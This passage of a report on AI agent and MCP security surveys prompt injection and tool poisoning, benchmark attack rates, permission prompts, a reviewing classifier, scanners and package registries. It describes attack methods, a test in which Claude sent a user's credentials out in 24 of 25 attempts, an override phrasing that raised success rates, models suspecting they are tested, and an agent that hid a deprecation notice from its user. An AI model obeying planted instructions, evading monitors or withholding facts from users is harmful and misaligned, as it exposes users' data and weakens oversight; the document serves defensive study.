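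Several hard limits don't stop this attack because the analyst is allowed to read the invoices and the agent is allowed to contact the server. A narrower rule would work better. The company could limit the bank-detail tool's input to a supplier's name and account number, and have ordinary software copy both from the supplier database. The model then couldn't include the summary in what it sends to the tool. But somebody has to write that rule for this particular tool, and a user who adds a new server every week probably won't.

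The companies also differ on how much monitoring can do. Microsoft recommends combining logs from several systems to detect unusual sequences of actions. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned result has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this slows the agent. Logs remain useful for determining how far a known attack went. When another security program raises an alarm, OpenAI (2026) uses its Codex logs to see what the user asked for and which actions were approved.

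### What each company asks of whom

Some of this guidance is more current than the rest. Google promised a longer technical paper in its 2025 paper. Microsoft's newer MCP guidance dates from June 30, 2026. OpenAI keeps its MCP developer guide up to date, and the examples now use GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Guidance | Developers and organizations | Users | The company itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Díaz and colleagues, for Google | Limit permissions to the current task; log actions | Confirm critical actions; check and revoke permissions | Train and test models; enforce rules outside them |
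| Microsoft on MCP | Approve servers; review changed descriptions; turn on only the tools an agent needs | Approve high-impact actions | Provide filters, access controls and logs |
| OpenAI on MCP and OpenAI on Atlas | Connect only to trusted servers; review the data sent to them | Give narrow instructions; stay logged out where possible; read confirmation requests | Search for new attacks and train models on them |
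| Anthropic on containment | Restrict the agent's surroundings first; try unreviewed remote servers on fake data | Supervise only what they have the expertise to judge | Build sandboxes; review the servers in its directory |

The four companies agree on most of this. Anthropic emphasizes hard limits the most and advises developers to build them before trying to steer the model. OpenAI also puts hard limits first for Codex but can't do so to the same extent for Atlas.

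### Can one attack get through every layer?

Suppose a filter, a trained model and a reviewing model each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss one attack in a thousand. But all three are language models or similar classifiers, perhaps trained on many of the same examples, so a message that gets past one may well get past the others. In the worst case, they would all miss the same one in ten. Attackers can also keep rewriting a message until all three miss it.

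A test inside Anthropic in February 2026 showed how this can happen. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. It looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-based defenses evaluate an action partly by whether the user wanted it, and here the user had supplied the instructions. These defenses all relied on the user's instructions reflecting the user's intent, so adding another of the same kind would probably not have helped.

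The companies' answer is to combine different kinds of defense. In the credentials test, a sandbox that kept the agent away from the credentials or blocked the outside address would have stopped the theft, however convincing the prompt was. This is a good reply, but it implies that the number of layers matters much less than whether at least one is a hard limit that covers the attack. The developers of Google's sample customer-service agent reasoned the same way. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* explains that they assumed someone might manipulate the agent, so they put the checks on its actions outside the model.

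Hard limits can also share weaknesses. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project, so every protection that depended on the user's decision came too late. Anthropic also found that established sandboxing software held up well, while the failures were in parts it had written itself, such as Claude Cowork's proxy. Each new layer adds software that must be written correctly. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* acknowledges that layers add complexity, slow agents down and sometimes block legitimate work.

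### Does the guidance shift risk to customers?

Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* complains that the industry's response to these dangers is to have users monitor their agents. Some of the companies' documents support the complaint. OpenAI tells developers that it has not verified remote MCP servers, and its *App Security Whitepaper* asks administrators who use developer mode to watch for prompt injection and malicious servers themselves. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks developers whether their agents have narrow permissions and good logs, but disclaims any liability for losses from using it. Many of the controls Microsoft recommends are its own products.

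The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that these four companies founded, calls agent security a "shared responsibility" in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains why a model's maker can't secure an agent alone. The customer chooses the agent's tools and environment, and even a well-trained model can do harm if it has too many tools or runs in an exposed environment. Anthropic can't know which of a company's folders contain salaries, or whether the company's agent needs to send email.

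That is a fair reason to leave permissions to customers, at least to organizations with security staff. The companies also do some of the work through their default settings. By default, OpenAI's developer interface requires approval before it sends any data to an MCP server, and Codex starts with network access off. Customers can change both settings.

The reply is weaker for individual users. A user can't review a tool description that the host doesn't display, and people soon stop reading requests they nearly always approve. OpenAI also advises users to avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". That probably helps, but the user in OpenAI's demonstration had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

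## Can models learn to ignore planted instructions?

Users would have much less to watch for if models reliably ignored instructions planted by strangers. The companies train their models to do this, while systems like CaMeL restrict what the agent can do because their designers assume the training will sometimes fail. Which approach deserves more effort depends partly on how often current models still follow planted instructions, which is hard to measure.

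### How researchers measure resistance

In a typical test, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, such as summarizing the day's email, and plant text where the agent will read it. One email might contain an instruction to forward a password-reset link to an outside address. The researchers then check the agent's tool calls, and the attack succeeded if the agent forwarded the link. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

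The researchers have to decide where to put the planted text, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether an agent that starts on the attacker's task and then stops has failed. They also have to decide whether the attacker can adapt. In a static test, every model faces the same prewritten attacks. An adaptive attacker sees how a defense responds and rewrites the attack to get around it. Static tests take little effort to run and make models easy to compare, but developers can train a model on similar attacks, and a real attacker can try something else.

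A test should also measure whether the agent still does its job, since an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. The security company Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but users would notice a difference. Opus explained its refusals, while Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time.

### Tests of poisoned descriptions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of tool poisoning. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases (later papers report 1,312) with help from language models. In each case, the model received a harmless request, the server's real tools and one poisoned tool. The poisoned tool's description contained an instruction to do something harmful with one of the real tools, as in Invariant's email attack. The attack counted as successful only if the model carried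 out that instruction.

On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%. The most effective attacks changed an input to a tool the user already wanted to use, such as the recipient of an email. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but some of the findings are still useful for interpreting newer results. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models tested, had a rate of only 14.9%, perhaps because it was bad at following complicated instructions of any kind. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its rate from 23.7% to 58.5%.

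The location of the planted text also matters. Wang and colleagues took attacks that other researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. They think the attacks failed because the text no longer specified when the model should act. A model's score on planted emails may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles poisoned descriptions, and vice versa.

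Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resistance to planted instructions depended heavily on their wording. When the researchers put an "important" label in front of the planted text, much as Invariant had done, the attack's success rate for changed inputs fell from 47.7% to 6.4%. When they instead told the model to ignore its previous instructions, the rate rose to 53.7%. The model may have learned a resistance that depends more on the label than on the request that follows it.

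The attacks in MCPTox were static. *MCP-ITP* (2026) automates the writing of poisoned descriptions. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports a success rate of 84.2% for MCP-ITP.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared hosts instead of models, testing seven in November 2025 with four poisoned tools. One tool was nearly a copy of Invariant's addition tool. The other three tried, respectively, to log the user's use of other tools, display a link that hid its real destination, and download and run a script. In the table, "partial" means the attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

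| Host | Model | Reading private files | Recording tool use | Misleading link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
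| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| LangFlow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Their results support this only weakly, because Cursor, the worst host, was not running the same model as the others. Some of the "safe" results also have little to do with security. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that the attack could not produce a clickable link. Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly instructed to, which does not test whether they obey planted text.

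The study provides better evidence for training models to ignore planted instructions. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions, and much of the protection came from models that refused to follow the instructions. Claude Desktop, for example, did not check the descriptions, but its model refused to read the private files.

### Published defenses against adaptive attackers

By 2025, researchers had published many defenses that seemed to stop nearly every attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of them. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which use defenses of these kinds. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated methods and a public competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the twelve then failed over 90% of the time.

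One defense was spotlighting, the method of marking untrusted text that Microsoft recommends. Static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model specially trained by its developers to resist injection, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. Adaptive attacks also beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. On a selected set of scenarios, human competitors together beat every defense, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

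These attackers had plenty of computing power, which a real attacker might lack, and in the automated tests of filters they could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails somebody's agent usually gets no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break, and that security researchers normally assume the attacker knows the design. That seems the right standard for judging a company's claim that its product prevents prompt injection. But the results don't show how often ordinary attackers would succeed, and the researchers agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

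They also did not test CaMeL or any similar design. Their results weaken the case for relying on trained models and filters but don't show that restricting the agent works better.

The paper gives some reason for optimism about training. In earlier research on image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, but training against new attacks generated as the model learned produced meaningful resistance. OpenAI's training with an automated attacker is roughly like the second method.

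### Results for the models of 2026

Resistance has improved a great deal since those tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. However, the attacks behind the 99.79% figure came from the same family of automated attackers that OpenAI uses in training, so the model may do worse against attackers who work differently.

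The security company Gray Swan provides a useful outside check with a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Anthropic published the following results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, as reported in The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

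| Model | Attack success rate after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Both companies have released newer models since then, including GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack success rates as high as 92% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in an earlier Gray Swan comparison, from November 2025. Results that old are a poor guide to either company's current models.

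The models' ranking depends on the test. In Anthropic's test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without additional safeguards. Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93%, although it did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. When Anthropic turned on a filter for incoming text and a second check on risky actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The result is excellent, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the true rate is zero. Even if attacks worked in 2% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no successes about 7% of the time.

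How often attacks succeed depends on the setting and on how they reach the model. VentureBeat reported in February that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

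Independent researchers have found attacks that work despite low attack success rates in coding tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarized Anthropic's system card, adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, published a month later, veganmosfet (2026) got the same model to run untrusted code when the user had asked only for a summary of a simple repository. The attack failed in some of the ten trials, and the researcher thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than Opus 4.8.

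Newer models may also be harder to test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. A model that recognizes a test may be unusually careful about planted text, but it might be less careful with an attack that looks like an ordinary supplier email.

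### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 attempts at a 1% success rate, this gives the 63% chance mentioned earlier (1 − 0.99^100). In Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 was 0.2%. At that rate, an attacker would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about an 86% chance in 1,000.

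Real attempts are not independent, however. The table compares the formula with what testers measured.

| Model and test | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
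| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that attacks always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but repeated attempts in the same scenario don't help the attacker, because if the first fails, the rest will too.

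The formula can also be too optimistic. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. But somebody may notice the failed attempts and block the attacker.

None of this helps much against an attacker who has many targets. Someone who sends one planted email to 10,000 agents, each with a 0.2% chance of obeying it, can expect about 20 successes. That average holds even if the agents' failures are correlated. But if all the agents run the same model, the results may vary widely from one email to the next, with most emails fooling no agents and an occasional one fooling thousands.

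### How scoring changes the result

Anyone comparing defenses also has to know what the testers counted as a success. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş show this by auditing CASCADE, their own layered defense for MCP. It checks text against fixed rules and known examples, then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. They tested it on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious.

In one run, CASCADE referred 68.5% of all the texts to a person. If those referrals count as detections, it caught 94.77% of the malicious texts and wrongly flagged 11.70% of the harmless ones. If only blocks count, it caught 0.80% and wrongly blocked 1.51%. A company that saw only the first pair of figures might not realize that its staff would have to read more than two thirds of the traffic.

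The researchers then added a language model to review some of the doubtful texts. It turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, nearly all of them correctly, and cut the share that needed human review to 38.6%. If referrals count as detections, the detection and false alarm rates did not change, so they don't reflect the extra layer's main benefit or its drawback, which is that it blocked another 49 harmless texts.

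The choice of test texts also affected the results. About two thirds of them consisted of a shorter text inside one of five fixed templates. The templates for malicious texts contained suspicious phrases of their own, but the one for harmless texts did not. A rule based only on the template would have caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. When the researchers removed duplicates and all texts that used templates, CASCADE's detection rate fell to 85.84% and its false alarm rate rose to 21.13%, even with referrals counted as detections.

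The researchers deserve credit for publishing this. The first version of their paper, in April 2026, had reported one component's results as those of the whole system. They also found problems in other people's work. Only three of the six other MCP defenses they reviewed came with a usable false alarm rate. One paper claimed in its abstract that successful attacks fell by up to 94%, but its table showed average reductions of 37% to 51%.

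### What each side can claim

Supporters of hardening models can fairly say that it works much better than in 2025. *MCPTox* found that more capable models were often easier to fool, but Opus 5 resists attacks better than Opus 4.8 did. Training can also help where no rule applies. It can avoid the large drop in completed tasks that CaMeL caused, provided the model doesn't learn to refuse too much harmless work.

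A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee safety. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can show that a defense is broken but can't prove that it is robust.

People who want to restrict the agent can guarantee protection, but only against the actions their restrictions cover. Their argument requires only that attackers sometimes succeed, which every Gray Swan result above supports, so it holds even if models are harder to fool than they were in 2025. But CaMeL's results with GPT-5.5 show that restrictions don't always make a measurable difference.

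The harm from an occasional failure depends on what the agent can do. Suppose 10,000 companies use an invoice agent that can pay up to $5,000 at a time, and a fraudster sends each of them one planted invoice. At a success rate of 0.2%, the fraudster can expect about 20 payments, worth up to $100,000 in total. A fixed list of approved bank accounts would block them all. If the same agents only summarized newsletters, 20 bad summaries would hardly justify maintaining a list.

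## Can users, scanners and registries tell which tools are safe?

Much of the guidance on agents depends on approvals. Users approve tool calls, companies approve servers, and registries (public catalogs of servers) decide what to list. Scanners, programs that look for signs of an attack, are supposed to help all of them. But a tool is much harder to approve once and rely on for years than a supplier's bank account, because the tool's code can change and the person approving it rarely sees that code.

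### What an approval covers

Suppose an agent is about to send an email through an MCP server. A well-designed host displays the recipient, the subject and the whole message, so an attentive user can spot a stranger's address. But the user can't see what the server's code will do with the message, and can't always tell whether the agent is following their request or an instruction planted in a document it read earlier.

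Approving a server is a bigger commitment than approving a single call, since it covers calls the agent hasn't made yet. Anthropic points out that a user can read the code of a local server and keep the same version, while the operator of a remote server can change its behavior at any time. Even a careful review of a remote tool is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave a month later.

### How often people notice a dangerous command

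Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The important measure is how people respond to the few bad requests.

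Anthropic tested whether users refuse dangerous commands with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which a model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

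The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, developers would have to be much more careful to close a gap that large, and their habits on their own machines are not very reassuring. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off, and many users have written rules that approve, for example, any command that runs Python, which in practice approves almost anything.

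Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen different ones for different kinds of work.

### Would fewer prompts help?

A common reply is that people review badly because software asks them too often, and that they might read the requests if the host asked only about the few actions that matter. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 for sandboxing, which cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Later figures offer some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests before they click.

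But a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as preferring to write the code another way. Even the testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so tiredness explains why they got worse but not why they did badly from the start. It may help more to ask people about things they can judge. Many users who would approve a long shell command without understanding it would hesitate if the host told them the command would publish a private file.

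Sandboxing also helps less with MCP than the 84% figure might suggest. According to Claude Code's documentation, MCP servers still run directly on the machine if a user turns on only the sandbox for shell commands.

Auto mode goes further by having a classifier make most routine approval decisions instead of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tools' results and the agent's commentary so that neither planted text nor the agent's arguments can lead the classifier to approve an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

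In March the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked it with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

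Like the user, the classifier can evaluate a request to email a colleague, but it can't tell whether the server will also send a copy to someone else.

### What a hash covers

The alternative is to check a tool before anyone uses it and then make sure it stays the same. Hashes, the short fingerprints that Invariant wanted hosts to use for pinning, help with the second step because changing even one letter of a text completely changes its hash.

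mcpseal, a small program for pinning MCP tools, shows how this works in practice. It sits between the host and the servers and checks every tool definition a server sends against a hash it stored during setup. If the two hashes differ, it blocks the definition before the host receives it and displays the old and new descriptions.

This reliably catches a changed description, though the user still has to decide whether the new text is harmful. It doesn't catch a change to the server's code, because the hash covers only the definition.

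A developer can also pin the code by telling the host to run one exact release of a server. However, most programs rely on dozens of packages that other people wrote, called dependencies, and pinning the server doesn't necessarily pin those. Members of the Lean community (2025), who use a proof-checking language, had this problem in August 2025. One of their MCP servers stopped working because the program that launched it had automatically installed a newer version of the MCP software kit. The maintainer fixed the problem by requiring one exact version. This wasn't an attack, but a malicious update could have arrived the same way.

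### Fifteen versions of one release

In November 2026, the security company Corelight described an MCP server whose dependencies kept changing, although its settings named a single release and nobody had touched them. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, James Lagermann of Corelight examined an administrator's workstation in the company's lab, where the server ran with fifteen different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including the encryption library and the MCP software kit itself.

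The cause was uvx, a popular launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. The server's developers had published a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, but uvx ignored it. About once every two days, uvx rebuilt the server's environment and fetched whatever versions the public index then offered. Servers on the workstation could reach the company's firewall and other management systems, so malicious code in any of those packages would have had the same access.

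Lagermann then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogs and Corelight's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed or rebuilt the server. Developers who follow the instructions can therefore end up with code that nobody has reviewed. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate the rate among all servers.

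To stop packages from changing, Corelight installed five servers once from lock files, turned off update checks and launched them directly. None of their packages changed over two weeks and 457 launches. But frozen software becomes outdated. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security. Someone has to keep watching for flaws and updating the lock file. A company can assign this to its staff, but most individual users won't do it.

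### What surveys of public servers found

Pinning is useful only if the pinned version was safe. Several research teams have scanned thousands of public servers to find out how many are safe.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,899 open-source servers. SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker, found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. The most common, found in 3.6%, was a password or key left in the code or settings. SonarQube found none in the official servers, which companies publish for their own products.

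The paper is better known for reporting that 5.5% of servers had signs of tool poisoning. That figure comes from a much smaller sample than the full 1,899. The researchers tried to run mcp-scan, Invariant's scanner, on 83 servers and succeeded with 73. The 5.5% is four of those servers, and the paper calls the poisoning in them "potential". With so few servers, the scanner's true rate of warnings could easily be anywhere between 2% and 13%.

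In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found no poisoned tools in a far larger study, which covered the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and the source code of 14,353 of them. The scanner looked for phrases such as orders to hide something from the user or to read a password file first. It recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, so the result is weaker evidence about the rest, and it would have missed an attacker who avoided the obvious phrases. But Li and Gao had also found few suspicious descriptions the year before, so crude poisoning of the kind Invariant demonstrated is probably rare in public registries.

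Ordinary carelessness is more common. Kraishan's scanner flagged 9.6% of the servers as exposed on a network, for example because login checks were turned off. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 6.8%.

In the most useful part of the study, Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's warnings by hand and judged 56% of them right. Only 7 of the 42 warnings about unsafe use of the command line were right. Critics of MCP often cite Equixly's finding that 43% of servers had this flaw, but that figure is hard to interpret without a similar check. Li and Gao counted 833 vulnerable servers across four registries, with rates from 1.2% in one to 4.4% in another. The surveys disagree partly because their scanners do, so the different percentages are not evidence of a trend.

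### How well scanners detect attacks

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 servers generated to be malicious, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. mcp-scan detected four, because it mainly examines tool descriptions and most of the servers had their attacks elsewhere. It also has to start a local server to read its descriptions, so malicious startup code runs before the user sees a warning. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, uses a language model to read the server's code. It was good at detecting malicious code but bad at detecting misleading text, and each scan took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents.

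Cisco's scanner did no better than chance in another test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran it with only its fixed rules, without the optional language model. The scanner caught 15.9% of the cases in which somebody had tampered with a server and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the harmless ones. If a registry with 10,000 servers, 10 of them malicious, relied on these rules, it could expect to catch one or two of the malicious servers and flag about 1,600 harmless ones. Its staff would soon stop reading the warnings, much as users stop reading prompts.

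Scans of real tools also produce many false alarms. Two of the researchers behind *MalTool* (2026) inspected 200 real tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicitly malicious behavior in any of them.

Using several scanners is of limited help because they often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) looked at skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install in the agent OpenClaw. Three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all of them had checked. In a sample that the researchers judged themselves, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that deserved a warning, and the worst caught 22%.

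Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the scanners look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of the registry where OpenClaw's users find skills, explains that antivirus programs search for malware in the code, while another scanner also checks what a skill has permission to do. No two scanners shared more than about a tenth of their combined warnings. A registry that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would block many harmless ones, while one that relied on a single scanner would miss the threats that scanner overlooks.

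### One extra line in an email tool

In September 2025, the company Koi Security reported what many writers called the first malicious MCP server in real use, a package called postmark-mcp. A developer with no connection to Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, had published it on npm, the JavaScript package registry. The package worked as advertised for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

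The attack involved no prompt injection. The agent called the right tool with the right recipient, and the email arrived. Neither a user who read every approval request in full nor auto mode's classifier would have found anything wrong. The tool's description didn't have to change, so its hash could have stayed the same, and a scanner that read only descriptions would have detected nothing.

Two ordinary precautions would have worked. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the extra line, and anyone who had checked who published the package would have learned that it wasn't Postmark. Registries are better placed than users to check provenance, meaning where software comes from and who made it.

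### What registries let in

To test registries, OX Security submitted its own harmless package to eleven of them, and nine accepted it. Because the package was harmless, the test doesn't show whether those nine would have kept a malicious one after someone complained. It does show that being listed in a registry was very little evidence of safety. OX advises people to use only official directories, such as GitHub's.

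Users often judge servers by popularity instead, but Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub star count and the number of problems in its code. Many servers are also unmaintained. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of the projects it found across six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned.

Registries also keep poor records of change. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed something without changing any of their identifiers. Most of these had rewritten their general description in the registry, which is usually innocent. More worryingly, 370 servers had kept their names but moved to a different host, so an application that followed the new listing would send its users' data to that host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry has no way to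 distinguish a routine move from a takeover. It also doesn't store tool descriptions, so nobody can look up a tool's past descriptions there.

Kraishan wants registries to record every version of a tool's definition and hosts to ask for new consent when a server changes. Both seem sensible, especially the record, which would let researchers find a poisoned description after the fact. But among servers that changed at all, half made their first change on the day they appeared. Asking users about every change would add to the many prompts they already approve.

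Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, does more of the checking itself. In December 2025, it announced that it would tie the servers in its catalog to exact versions of their source code, use AI to help audit changes, and label publishers by how much it trusts them (Docker, 2025). This costs Docker money and limits how many servers it can list, which may be why open registries do less.

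### Servers that agents remember

All this assumes that somebody chooses a server from a registry. Often the agent chooses. In November 2026, Glow Labs, the research team of a security company, reviewed transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an MCP server that its owner no longer maintained. In 98% of them, the agent seemed to have recalled the package's name from its training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*. (That isn't 98% of all sessions, because Glow looked only at ones where this had gone wrong.)

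In one example, a user wanted to connect to GitHub. GitHub maintains its own MCP server, but the agent picked an older one that Anthropic had written as a reference and archived in May 2025. Glow found four serious flaws in these old reference servers. The worst lets planted text make an agent run any command on the user's machine through a tool meant to control a web browser. The maintainers told Glow they would not fix it because the server is no longer maintained. Nobody has reported an attack.

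Looking up a package doesn't necessarily help. In another session the agent checked the package on npm, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user about the notice. The old packages are also hard to remove, because npm lets an owner withdraw one only if it has few downloads, a single owner and no other public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week.

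These servers would pass many of the checks described so far, because they came from a reputable company, their code doesn't change and they contain no malware. Hosts could refuse to install deprecated packages, which seems the most practical remedy, but each host would have to do it. Glow, itself a security company, also suggests that security companies could block the servers with the hooks that many hosts provide.

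### What carries over from npm and PyPI

Developers have dealt with malicious packages for years, and IT Brew's *Developer tips* collects some of their usual advice. The table applies that advice to MCP.

| Remedy | What it does | How far it helps with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | Fixes the exact version of every dependency | Works for local servers if the launcher uses it; a remote server's operator can still change the code |
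| Cooldown | Delays new versions for one to three days, so that others may discover malware first | Works for local servers if somebody discovers the malware in time |
| Approved list | Requires someone to approve each new package | Keeps out unknown servers, and abandoned ones if the reviewer checks for them |
| Provenance record | Shows where a package came from and how its publisher built it | Exposes impostors; doesn't show that the publisher is honest |
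| Malware scan | Searches code for harmful behavior | Works on local code; often misses harmful text |
| Deprecation notice | Warns people away from abandoned packages | Works only if the agent heeds it or the host enforces it |

None of these remedies is perfect, even for ordinary packages. In May 2026, a worm spread through 633 malicious package versions on npm after an attacker obtained a single stolen token, and its packages carried valid provenance records. A three-day cooldown might not have stopped postmark-mcp either, since the bad version was available for about a week before Koi's report. But the remedies work well together, and most would apply to a local MCP server with little change. The flaws that Corelight and Glow found arose largely because developers didn't use them.

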